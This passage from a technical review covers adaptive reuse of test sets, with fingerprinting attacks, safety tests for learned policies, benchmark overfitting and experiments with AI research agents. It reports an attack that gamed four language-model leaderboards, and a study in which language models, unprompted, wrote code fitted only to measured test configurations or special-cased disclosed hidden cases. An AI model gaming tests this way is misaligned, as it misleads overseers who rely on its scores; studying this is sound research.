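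The union bound is also wasteful when policies are similar. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, study policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Two neighbouring cutoffs differ only for the people whose scores lie between them, so their results are strongly correlated. Their method works as follows:

1. Use 20% of the data to choose a short list of cutoffs, beginning with the one most likely to pass.
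2. Estimate the improvement from each cutoff on the remaining data, along with the correlations between the estimates.
3. Simulate many sets of random errors with those correlations, and set a margin large enough to cover the worst error in 95% of the sets.
4. Choose among the cutoffs whose lower bounds are above zero, or keep the current policy if there are none.

In two simulations with a 5% error limit, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as a t-test version of the single-candidate procedure from Thomas and colleagues. On data from a French job-search programme, it found one about 50% more often. The exact version of the single-candidate procedure found no improvements, although at least half of the cutoffs were better than the current policy. CSPI-MT's error limit holds only asymptotically, as the sample size grows, and only for one-step treatment decisions. The guarantee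 doesn't cover cutoffs added after someone has seen the test results.

The union bound requires a finite N, so it can't be applied directly to infinite classes. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) describes earlier work that replaces N with a covering number, the number of policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to one of them. Other work uses the Natarajan dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of choices between two actions in each situation.

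### All policies in a problem with few states

In problems with a limited number of states, a tester can cover every possible policy without multiplying importance weights over a long episode. In *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) use the log to estimate the average reward for each action in each state and the probability of each next state, which lets them calculate any policy's performance in the estimated model.

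Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let d be the smallest nonzero probability that the old policy reaches a particular state and takes a particular action there at a given step. To estimate performance to within τ, the method needs a number of episodes on the order shown below. The example has ten steps, five states and two actions, all equally common in the log, and a margin τ of 0.5 on a total return of up to 10.

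| Policies covered | Order of episodes | Example, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | H²/(dτ²) | 4,000 |
| Policies close to the best in the estimated model | H³/(dτ²) | 40,000 |
| All deterministic policies | H³S/(dτ²) | 200,000 |
| All policies, including randomised ones | H⁴S/(dτ²) | 2 million |

The third row comes from a union bound. A deterministic policy picks one of A actions in each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(HS) such policies. The logarithm of this number is HS ln A, so covering them all takes about HS times as much data as covering one. In the example there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, and covering them all takes less data than covering the histories of 100 unrestricted verdicts. The reverse holds if the run ends at the third approval.

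The second row is useful when a proposer optimises its candidate in the estimated model, because that candidate will be in the covered group. The group depends on the data, but Yin and colleagues prove that the bound holds anyway. They also prove that covering all deterministic policies takes at least order H³/(dτ²) episodes, so a better method could reduce the episode count in the third row by at most a factor of S.

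These results require the old policy to have tried every action in every state that any policy could reach. If the least common combination of state and action becomes ten times rarer, the number of episodes needed rises tenfold.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and distance from the old policy

A union bound normally uses the same margin of error for every policy in a class. PAC-Bayes bounds use a smaller margin for policies that the tester considered likely in advance. As *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) explains, the tester first chooses a distribution over policies, called the prior, without looking at the data. The proposer then uses the data to choose another distribution, called the posterior. The bound holds for every posterior at once, so it remains valid when the proposer chooses one adaptively.

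The candidate is a randomised policy that draws a policy from the posterior for each decision. In the bound of Sakhi and colleagues, the statistical allowance is (KL + ln(1/δ))/(λn). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and replaces the logarithm of the class size. If the prior gives equal weight to N policies and the posterior selects one, KL equals ln N, as in the union bound.

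Suppose a policy has many numerical parameters, and the prior is a normal distribution around the old policy's parameters with standard deviation s in each. Moving the centre by 3s gives a KL of 4.5, equivalent to a list of 90 policies, however many parameters there are. Moving it by 10s gives a KL of 50, equivalent to a list of about 5 × 10²¹. For 100 tests with unrestricted verdicts, the corresponding term from counting histories is about 69, so a PAC-Bayes bound has the smaller allowance for candidates within about 11.8s of the old policy. If the run stops at the third approval, this distance falls to about 4.9s. A larger s allows candidates to move further for the same KL, but also makes their behaviour more random.

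In 200 simulated problems, Sakhi and colleagues used the same log both to choose a policy and to calculate its guarantee. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of the greatest possible improvement over the old policy, and the chosen policy achieved 37%. The bound in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* cannot replace a safety test, because it limits how far a particular learning algorithm's policy can fall short of any competitor but does not give a lower bound for a candidate that comes from somewhere else.

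## Limits on what any method can achieve

The sample sizes in the earlier sections depend on particular methods and proofs, and better ones could reduce some of them. But in the worst case, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries on n records, and adding noise already allows about n². A better efficient method could therefore improve the constants and logarithmic factors, but the number of records needed to answer k queries would still grow like √k.

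Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved the first such limit, at about n³ queries, in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered it to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*. A method is efficient here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of records and the sizes of the records and queries.

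The limit applies even when large errors are allowed. On a scale from −1 to 1, a method that always answers 0 is never wrong by more than 1. Steinke and Ullman rule out any efficient method that has at least a 50% chance of coming within 0.99 of the true answer on, for example, 60% of the queries.

The proof uses only the sign of each answer, so a tester can't avoid the limit by reporting verdicts instead of scores. It assumes only that the test passes candidates that almost always win and fails candidates that almost always lose. A tester can avoid the limit by ending the run after a few approvals. Rejecting every candidate also avoids it, but this is safe and useless.

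The limit has little practical effect on short runs. With 1,521 records, n² is about 2.3 million, and the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The majority-vote attack is more informative about a run of 100 tests.

### How a proposer can identify the test records

The proof of the n² limit starts with a list of 2,000n possible records, all equally likely. The tester holds n records drawn from this list. The proposer knows the list but not which records the tester drew, and finds out as follows.

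1. Submit a query that gives every possible record a random value of +1 or −1. The balance between the two values varies from query to query.
2. Round the answer to +1 or −1. Raise the score of each record whose value matches it, and lower the scores of the others.
3. When a record's score passes a set level, conclude that the tester holds that record. Give it the value 0 in all later queries.
4. Repeat until the scores have exposed all the test records.

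The value of a record the tester doesn't hold has no effect on the answers, so the record's score moves up and down at random and is typically about √ℓ from zero after ℓ queries. To be accurate, the answers have to agree with the n test records often enough that those records' total score grows in proportion to ℓ. Their average score is therefore of order ℓ/n. This exceeds √ℓ once ℓ is larger than n², and the test records then stand out from the rest.

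A proposer that has identified every test record can submit a candidate that wins on those records and loses on all others. The candidate's sample share is 100%, but its true share is at most 1/2,000. A method that uses only the test records cannot distinguish this candidate from one that always wins.

The scoring scheme is a fingerprinting code, which cryptographers developed to trace pirated films. The distributor puts different hidden marks in each customer's copy. If several customers combine their copies to hide the marks, the code can still identify at least one of them. In the attack, the test records correspond to the customers who combine their copies, and the tester's answers correspond to the pirated film.

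Hardt and Ullman used an ordinary fingerprinting code, which takes about n² queries to find one record, so finding nearly all n records takes about n³. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code, designed for cases like a television series, where the distributor can cancel a pirate's subscription between episodes. This code finds all the pirates, which correspond to records here, in one run of order n² queries.

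Hardt and Ullman's attack can leave up to 500 test records unidentified, so it needs a different final query. The proposer tosses a coin to choose between a query that is 0 everywhere and one that is 1 on a random 0.2% of the possible records, then sets the chosen query to 0 on every record it has identified. Even if the proposer chose the second query, there is at least a 3% chance that all the remaining test records have the value 0, in which case the tester can't tell whether the true average is 0 or about 0.002. The proof therefore rules out only methods with errors below 0.0005.

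### What the proofs assume

The simplest version of the limit covers methods whose answers depend only on the query's values on the test records, such as exact averages, noisy averages and verdicts based on them. For these methods, the limit holds without any unproven assumption.

A more sophisticated method could examine the whole query, including its values on records outside the sample. To prevent this from helping, the proof gives each possible record its own secret key and encrypts the query's value on that record. The tester has keys only for the records in its sample, so it can decrypt only their values. This version covers every efficient method, but it assumes that secure encryption is possible, or more precisely, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

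A method with unlimited computing time could break ordinary encryption, so the version of the proof that covers such methods uses keys long enough that no amount of computation can break the encryption. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, each record must then be about n² bits long, where n is the number of records. Some real data sets have records this long. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome, and n² is only 250,000 for 500 patients.

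One objection is that the proposer in these attacks knows every secret key in the population, which a real proposer would not. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia that addresses this. In the 2023 version, someone other than the proposer chooses the population, so the proposer can't plant secrets in it, but answering many more than n² queries is still hard.

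The attack also affects privacy, which matters when the test records are patients' files. Steinke and Ullman consider a tester who holds a random half of a known list of 2n records. They prove that if an efficient method gives accurate sample averages for order n² adaptive queries, an attacker can work out which records the tester holds with at most 1% error, revealing almost the whole test set. With fewer than about n² queries, a tester can have both accuracy and differential privacy.

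### Why the tester needs secret randomness

Some remedies add random noise, while others, such as reporting only verdicts, are deterministic, meaning the same records and queries always produce the same answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that a deterministic method can fail after order n log n queries if the proposer has unlimited computing power. With probability at least 90%, at least one answer is then wrong by more than 0.1.

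The proof is easiest to follow for a method that uses only the query's values on the test records. The proposer knows the method, so it can work out how the method would respond with any possible test set. The proposer keeps a list of every test set that fits the answers so far, and looks for a query that will shorten the list whatever the answer.

1. Put all the possible records in a row. Consider the series of queries that give the value 1 to the first j records and 0 to the rest, for every j.
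2. The first query in this series is 0 everywhere, so an accurate answer must be near 0. The last is 1 everywhere, so an accurate answer must be near 1.
3. Moving from one query to the next changes the value of just one record. The answer can change only for test sets that contain that record.
4. Somewhere along the series, the majority of test sets on the list must therefore switch from answers of at most 0.5 to answers above 0.5. Since few of them can switch at a single step, they are divided at that point. Submitting one of the two queries there removes at least a tenth of the list, whatever the answer.

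Step 4 would fail if the changing record appeared in nearly all the remaining test sets. The proposer therefore excludes from the series any record that appears in at least 80% of those sets, and gives it the value 1 throughout. At most 1.25n records can meet this threshold, because each test set holds only n records.

With 20n possible records, the list starts with (20n)ⁿ test sets. Each query removes a tenth of the list, so only one test set remains after about n ln(20n)/ln(10/9) queries. The proposer then knows the test set and can force an error. For 1,521 records, this takes at most about 149,000 queries.

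The argument uses only whether each answer is above 0.5, so it also applies to verdicts. With no limit on approvals, counting histories allows the number of tests to grow in proportion to n. The new result shows that no deterministic method can improve on that growth by more than a logarithmic factor against every proposer. The constants in the two bounds are still far apart. With 1,521 records and a pass mark of 0.55, counting histories guarantees a whole-run error of at most 5% for only six unrestricted tests.

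Extending the proof to methods that examine the whole query was harder, because a deterministic method could use the encrypted values as a source of random numbers. Cohen and colleagues instead hide each record at a random position in a very large table and fill the unused positions with random bits. They obtained this part of the proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6), and it replaced two more limited results in the version they posted in July 2026.

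A small amount of randomness helps only a little. A method with b secret random bits can still fail after order n log n + b queries, so it needs about n² random bits to handle about n² queries. Known methods achieve this with roughly that many bits.

Against an efficient proposer, the random bits do not have to be truly random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. If a proposer could do more damage against pseudorandom noise than against real noise, it would itself be a way to tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues show that a tester can even take the seed from the data:

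1. Set aside half the records, and divide them into blocks.
2. Compare the first and second halves of each block in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. Because the records are independent draws, either half is equally likely to come first, so each comparison gives one fair random bit.
3. Expand these bits with a pseudorandom generator, and use the result to add noise to averages over the other half of the records.

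If at least 95% of the records set aside are identical, the tester answers every query with that query's value on the common record. The procedure is deterministic but still allows about n² queries from an efficient proposer. In practice, ordinary software can therefore supply the noise as long as the seed is secret. A proposer who knows the seed can calculate the noise, subtract it and recover the exact scores.

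### Assumptions that change the limit

The n² limit applies to methods that must work for every population and every proposer. A tester who knows more about the data may be able to answer far more queries.

When there are few possible records, a tester can estimate the probability of each one and answer queries from these estimates. The tester corrects the estimates only when an answer differs too much from the test data. Each correction brings them closer to the truth, so even a very long run needs few corrections. Such methods can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n. Cohen and colleagues describe a recent proof by Lyu and Talwar that their known query bound is tight.

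The drawback is the running time. If a record has 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about a million possible records, which a computer can handle easily. With 100 attributes, there are about 10³⁰, far too many to store. The attacks do not contradict these results, because they work only when the number of possible records is much larger than the sample. If the sample covers nearly everything that can occur, every query's sample average is close to its true average.

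*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* avoids the long running time by assuming that the tester can generate records from a known reference distribution. It also assumes that no record is more than 1/λ times as common in the real population as in the reference distribution, for some known λ between 0 and 1. This holds, for example, if the real population is what remains of a known population after an unknown filter that keeps at least a fraction λ of its records.

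Experiments and simulations can also satisfy the assumption if the inputs come from a known process and only a yes-or-no outcome is unknown. The reference distribution then pairs each input with a coin toss, and λ is one half. The running example fits if the tester can generate realistic situations but doesn't know which of the two actions wins in each.

For T queries with values of −1 or 1 and a margin of ε, the method needs order

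ln(T/ε)/(λε⁴) + ln(1/δ)/ε²

records. A margin of 0.05 in the share of wins is 0.1 on this scale. With λ at one half, the formula gives about 138,000 records for 100 queries and 231,000 for 10,000, leaving out the constants. The number of queries hardly matters, but halving the margin multiplies the requirement by about 16. The assumption also fails completely if the generator can never produce some situation that occurs in reality. In the fingerprinting attack, the real population is a tiny and secret part of the space of possible records, so λ would be extremely small for any reference distribution the tester could know.

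Other assumptions are too weak to preserve even the n² rate. When records depend on each other, even one fixed query can be impossible to answer. Rapoport and colleagues give an example in which every record in the sample is ½. The sample could come from a population whose samples are all ½s half the time and all 0s otherwise, or from one whose samples are all ½s half the time and all 1s otherwise. The true average is ¼ in the first population and ¾ in the second, but a tester who sees only ½s can't tell which one the sample came from.

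The known limits cover only queries whose averages would be reliable on a fresh sample. If those averages are normally within about 1/√n of the truth, a method that adds noise from a fixed distribution can answer at most about n queries. For a general margin ε, the limit is about 1/ε², provided larger errors are rare enough. The upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors. A method that adapts its noise to the query or the data might do better, because the impossibility proof does not cover it.

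### Benchmarks with several criteria

Blum and Hardt's Ladder handles many submissions with few records because it releases a score only after a clear improvement on the best so far. Allouah and Duchi show that this works much less well when users can rank submissions in several ways. They study a benchmark that scores each model on d criteria, where lower scores are better. Users may ask for any weighting of the criteria, and the benchmark reports the best weighted score so far.

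For a fixed accuracy and a fixed number of criteria d, the number of records needed grows like log k in the number of submissions k, as it does for the Ladder. But the constant factor can grow exponentially with d. Once d reaches order log k, the number of records needed is of order √k, as high as for answering every query. Squaring the number of submissions only doubles the number of criteria needed to reach this point.

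They explain the increase using frontier capacity. A model's profile is its list of scores on the criteria. Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence of profiles in which each one beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. The table shows their example with two criteria.

| Profile, in order of arrival | Equal weights | All weight on the second criterion |
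|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second profile beats the first by 0.1 under equal weights. The third does not improve on the best equal-weight score, so a Ladder that used only this weighting would reveal nothing new about it. But the third profile beats both earlier ones by at least 0.3 when all the weight is on the second criterion. Each of the three profiles in the sequence was therefore best at some point, with a margin of 0.1.

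Each new best score can reveal something about the test data. To prove the lower bound, Allouah and Duchi take a sequence of model profiles and attach an adaptive query to each, so that the query's average slightly shifts the model's score. The proposer then requests the weighting under which that model is best and can work out the query's average from the reported score. A benchmark that reports only best scores can therefore be made to answer arbitrary adaptive queries.

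Naming the best model without giving its score does not remove the limit. The proposer can submit two models with the same basic profile, one shifted by the unknown average and the other by a known amount. The winner shows which shift is larger. The proposer can narrow down the average by repeating this with new profiles and different known amounts.

Restricting the weightings helps much more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the frontier capacity is at most 1 + d/γ, where d is the number of criteria and γ is the margin. With five criteria and a margin of 0.1, this bound is 51. Under this restriction, the √k penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

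### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi ran their majority-vote attack on four benchmarks with five to ten criteria. The attack combines random rules for choosing between two language models into a final rule. With single-score feedback, the attacker sees a score only when it is a new best. With task-profile feedback, the attacker sees a rule's scores on all the tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

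The table shows how often the final rule came first among the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. It also shows the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions, in percentage points. In 90% of trials, the gap never exceeded this figure during the run.

| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, task profiles | Gap, single score | Gap, task profiles |
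|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100.0% | 3.5 | 11.9 |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks, with 250 trials per benchmark. The final rule never came first on the held-out questions, so every first place it took on the reused questions was false.

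The extra detail in task profiles had the largest effect on HELM Lite. Reporting a single score protected the ranking almost completely, while reporting task profiles let the attacker win falsely in nearly every trial. On LiveBench, a single score gave little protection even though the attacker made far fewer submissions. These attacks use random rules built to exploit the feedback, so they show that the weakness exists on real benchmarks but not how often ordinary development would trigger it.

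### One verdict for all constraints, or one for each

A safety test can also have several criteria. For example, a new treatment policy might have to improve survival without increasing the rates of four side effects. Allouah and Duchi's theorems concern weighted averages, whereas this test requires every criterion to be met. Counting histories applies directly to tests of this kind.

Suppose the tester reports one verdict and approves a candidate only if it passes all five constraints. An unsafe candidate violates at least one of them, so the tester can approve it only if the test of that constraint gives the wrong result. The chance of a false approval is therefore no higher than with a single constraint, and the proposer still learns only pass or fail. If each constraint has the same 0.05 margin as in the running example, the number of records needed does not change. The extra constraints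 make it harder for safe candidates to pass, because each one adds another chance to fail by bad luck.

Reporting a separate verdict on each constraint allows 32 possible messages per test. The table shows how this affects the number of records when the run stops at the third approval.

| Feedback on five constraints, 100 tests | Records for 5% whole-run error |
|---|---|
| One verdict | 3,004 |
| One verdict, plus the first constraint that failed | about 33,600 |
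| A verdict on every constraint | about 69,000 |

The limit on approvals barely helps in the last row, because a candidate can now fail in 31 different ways and the proposer learns something different from each.

To fix a candidate that fails, developers often need to know which constraint it violated. The tester can give them that detail from a separate development set and report only the combined verdict from the protected test set. The development set can be reused freely.

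## How much harm reuse does in practice

The proofs and attacks in the earlier sections show what a proposer could do to a reused test set. Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, mostly without any of the remedies, and studies have found much less damage than the worst case allows. But most of this evidence comes from large test sets and comparisons between models, so it may not apply to a safety test with few records and a fixed threshold.

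### New test sets for old benchmarks

For most of a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, and often tuned the classifiers on the same images that determined their scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original steps for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every classifier they tried was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

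They divide each drop into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, which is the difference between a model's score on the reused test set and its true accuracy on the population those images came from
- the distribution gap, which is the difference between its true accuracy on the old population and on the new one
- the sampling error in the new test set

The third part is at most about one point on ImageNet at 95% confidence, so it can't explain the drop. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more accuracy, because researchers had had more chances to fit them to the test set, but they lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, and the order of the models hardly changed.

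Recht and colleagues also drew three ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs, using a different rule for each set about how many human labellers had to agree that a photograph showed its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original score to 2.1 points above it. Small differences in labelling can therefore create a distribution gap large enough to produce a drop of the observed size without any overfitting.

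One form of overfitting could still have gone undetected, because if reuse had raised every model's score by about the same amount, the models' ranking would not have changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new images from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Most Kaggle competitions meet that condition. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, also 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

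In 34 of these competitions, the score was accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two points, and it was roughly as likely to be negative as positive. Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, but even there the differences in the largest competitions were only about one point. One of those competitions had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public records. A majority-vote attack with that many submissions on coin-toss labels would have scored about 70% on the public records, 20 points above its true accuracy.

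Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of overfitting with a more sensitive test. They calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as mild overfitting would produce. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, even though many entrants use the same software. On test sets this large, it also detects differences too small to matter.

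The five exceptions had unusual test data. In one, the data split was not truly random. Another had only 90 records in its public test set, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209 records. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 records as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they say a reliable recommendation would need broader study.

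Kaggle's rules may also have limited the harm. Entrants knew that private data would decide the winner, so they had a reason to distrust a lucky public score. A proposer that gains only by passing a safety test has no reason to distrust a lucky pass.

### Why ordinary searches overfit so little

One explanation is that researchers submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. A majority-vote attack gains much less from combining models that share most of their errors.

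Similarity also helps explain why rankings survive. If two equally accurate models get different results on 15% of 50,000 images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.15/50,000), or about 0.17 percentage points. With independent errors, it would be about 0.28 points. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels when we compare them, although it remains in each score.

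Mania and colleagues calculate that, for models fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 tests on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping every score within one percentage point of its true value, and that accounting for similarity between models allows about four times as many. They also prove a bound for models chosen adaptively, but it requires similarity among all the models a proposer might have submitted after any series of scores. The 66 classifiers come only from the series that actually occurred, so they make the similarity explanation plausible but don't show that this condition holds.

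Another explanation is that ordinary analysts don't make full use of what they have seen. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, model an analyst whose memory fades. Any difference that an early answer makes to the analyst's state shrinks by a factor λ, below 1, at every later step. The analyst therefore behaves almost like someone who remembers only the most recent answers. With one query per round, a tester can answer t queries on n records with an error of order √(K ln(t)/n), ignoring further logarithmic factors, where

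K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ).

K is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9, and about 458 when λ is 0.99. Zrnic and Hardt prove a related result for analysts who give later answers less and less weight. Some algorithms fit the model exactly. In value iteration, a standard method for finding good policies, λ is the discount on future rewards.

These proofs are about a model of analysts and don't establish how quickly real analysts forget. An AI agent that saves every result to a file and rereads the file may hardly forget anything.

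### Experiments with AI research agents

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tests a third explanation, that successful strategies have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the strategy that survives is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. AI agents make this testable because a new agent knows nothing about an earlier run except what its instructions contain. The experiment had four steps:

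1. An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. A second agent read the explorer's records and described the strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A new agent, the reproducer, received only this description and the training data, and trained its own model.
4. The researchers compared the validation scores of the two models.

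The eight datasets included census records, film reviews, photographs, ordinary text and human preferences between chatbot answers. On all eight, the explorer's validation scores stayed close to its scores on a hidden holdout. The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 for each of the 41 models that had set a new best score. For 38 of them, the reproducer beat the explorer's score or came within 5% of it. On the six datasets where the researchers also tried a blank description, reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the descriptions contained useful information.

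A 5% tolerance is generous, because a reproducer could fall from 94% accuracy to 89.3% and still count as a match. The formal guarantee is also loose. With 5,000 validation records and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the description-length theorem allows an error of about 20 percentage points for a 32-token strategy. The result helps explain why the explorers did not overfit, but it doesn't guarantee that their scores are accurate.

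The researchers then reran the explorers with the one-bit ladder in place of full scores. On all eight datasets, these explorers did as well on the holdout as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points. Hiding the scores therefore had little or no negative effect on performance in these tasks, which supports using verdict-only feedback where it needs fewer records.

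The agents did overfit when they could read the validation records and were told to maximise the validation score. For five datasets the researchers also used smaller validation sets, in one case 200 records instead of 5,000. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Because several conditions changed at once, we cannot tell how much the instruction alone contributed.

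Compression detected all 38 overfitted checkpoints. Reproducers given descriptions of up to 128 tokens fell more than 5% short of the explorer at every one of them, and at only six of the other 64 checkpoints. A failed reproduction is a useful warning sign, but a 10% gap is large for a safety test. In the running example, it is the difference between a true share of 0.50 and the pass mark of 0.55.

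### Choosing settings on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much a score rises when someone uses the test set to choose a model's settings. They used five benchmarks, with eight model designs on each and 30 runs per design. In each run, they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, selected one by its validation score and one by its test score, and compared the two on the test set. The table shows averages over the eight designs for three of the benchmarks. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points.

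| Benchmark | Gain from choosing on the test set | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 1.13 | 2.18 | 41% |
| MRPC (paraphrased sentences) | 1.28 | 1.34 | 13% |

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of benchmark and design, but usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When there was no gain, both methods had nearly always selected the same model. The ranking of the eight designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. On the new CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues, the models the two methods selected did about equally well, so the gain came from luck on the original test records.

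Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel able to report such tuning openly, because it rarely changes which model ranks first. But their random search did not use earlier scores to choose settings. The experiment therefore measures the effect of picking the best from a fixed list, which the union bound already covers, not the effect of adaptive choice. They acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gains.

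### A search that fitted its benchmark unprompted

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied a search that did respond to its results. Three language models wrote programs for graphics processors on 22 tasks. In each round, the model saw how fast its program ran and whether the output was correct in a few test configurations, such as particular input sizes. The search kept a new program if it scored higher than the last one kept. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program in a configuration that the search had not used. The instructions did not ask the models to exploit the benchmark, and the task descriptions required programs that worked in general.

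Of the 65 final programs, 53 were at least 5% faster than the starting program in the measured configurations. In 16 of these, the improvement did not carry over to the new configuration:

- Nine were tuned to the measured configurations and did little or nothing for others. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the original when a certain parameter was 2, the only value measured, but 10% slower when it was 3.
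- Two gave wrong results.
- Three used a strategy that suited only the measured sizes or data.
- Two were genuine improvements, but the hardware was already close to its limit in the new configuration.

Leaving out the last two, 14 of the 53 improvements (26%) failed because the program fitted its benchmark too closely. This count excludes four programs that passed using special code for the supposedly hidden configuration, which the task descriptions had disclosed by mistake.

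These failures differ from the sampling error in the running example. The new configurations were not fresh draws from the same population, so the study measures the combined effect of fitting to particular test conditions and then changing those conditions. The test sets were also tiny. For a case with three configurations and ten rounds, Gallego calculates that certifying the score to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 configurations, even with one-bit feedback, and the search had far more detailed feedback than that. Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once and presents the work as evidence that the problem exists rather than a precise estimate of how often it occurs.

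A policy tested on logged data could fail in the same way if it can recognise the kinds of situation in the log. It might act well in those situations and badly in others, and the test would not reveal the difference.

### What carries over to safety tests

An absolute threshold can mislead even when rankings are stable. If a rule had approved every ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of at least 75%, at least 30 of those that Recht and colleagues tested would have passed on the old images, and none on the new ones. The change in the images probably caused most of that drop, but anyone relying on the threshold would have been misled whatever the cause. Choosing settings on the test set also inflates scores, though by less. On MRPC it raised them by about 1.3 points, enough to pass a model whose true score is one point below the threshold.

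Comparing each candidate with the current policy, as in the running example, removes some of the error the two share. But a candidate that the proposer has tuned on the test records still has an advantage over a current policy that has not been tuned on them. Fregonara and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind favour the tuned model.

Some measurements suggest that reusing a small test set is riskier than reusing a large one. Four of Kaggle's five exceptions had few records or few independent people. The gains from choosing on the test set were also much larger on MNIST-1D and MRPC, with about 4,000 records each, than on CIFAR-10, with 60,000. But small sets also produce larger random differences, so the Kaggle exceptions are not clear cases of overfitting. If 30 unrelated candidates all had a true share of 0.50, the highest score would be too high by about 0.5 percentage points on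 average with 50,000 records, and by about 2.6 with 1,521.

The concern about rare harms is inferred from arithmetic. Suppose a policy causes serious harm in one episode in 1,000, so 10,000 test episodes contain about ten harmful ones. If a search picks a version of the policy that happens to avoid five of those but is no safer in general, the measured rate of harm halves. Changing five results out of 10,000 would move an accuracy score by only 0.05 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in a study of benchmarks. Mild overfitting in average accuracy is therefore little evidence about how tests for rare events behave.

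The concern about heavy-tailed off-policy estimates also rests mostly on inference. In the earlier ten-step example, a log of 50,000 episodes, the same size as ImageNet's set of 50,000 images, would contain only about 49 episodes that match the candidate's actions. The nearest case on Kaggle is the competition with thousands of recordings from seven people. Daedalus2 and SPIN reused off-policy test data and had low or near-target error rates, but their proposers learned very little from each test.

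Studies have tested automated proposers over only part of the relevant range. The explorer agents ran for up to several hundred rounds without overfitting, but they had at least 5,000 validation records. The REUSE experiment allowed at most 1,600 comparisons per run, and the much longer runs against multi-criteria benchmarks were deliberate attacks. We can't tell from these results what an ordinary agent would do over many thousands of trials on a small test set. It could try very different candidates and remember every score, in which case the explanations based on similar models and fading memory would no longer apply.

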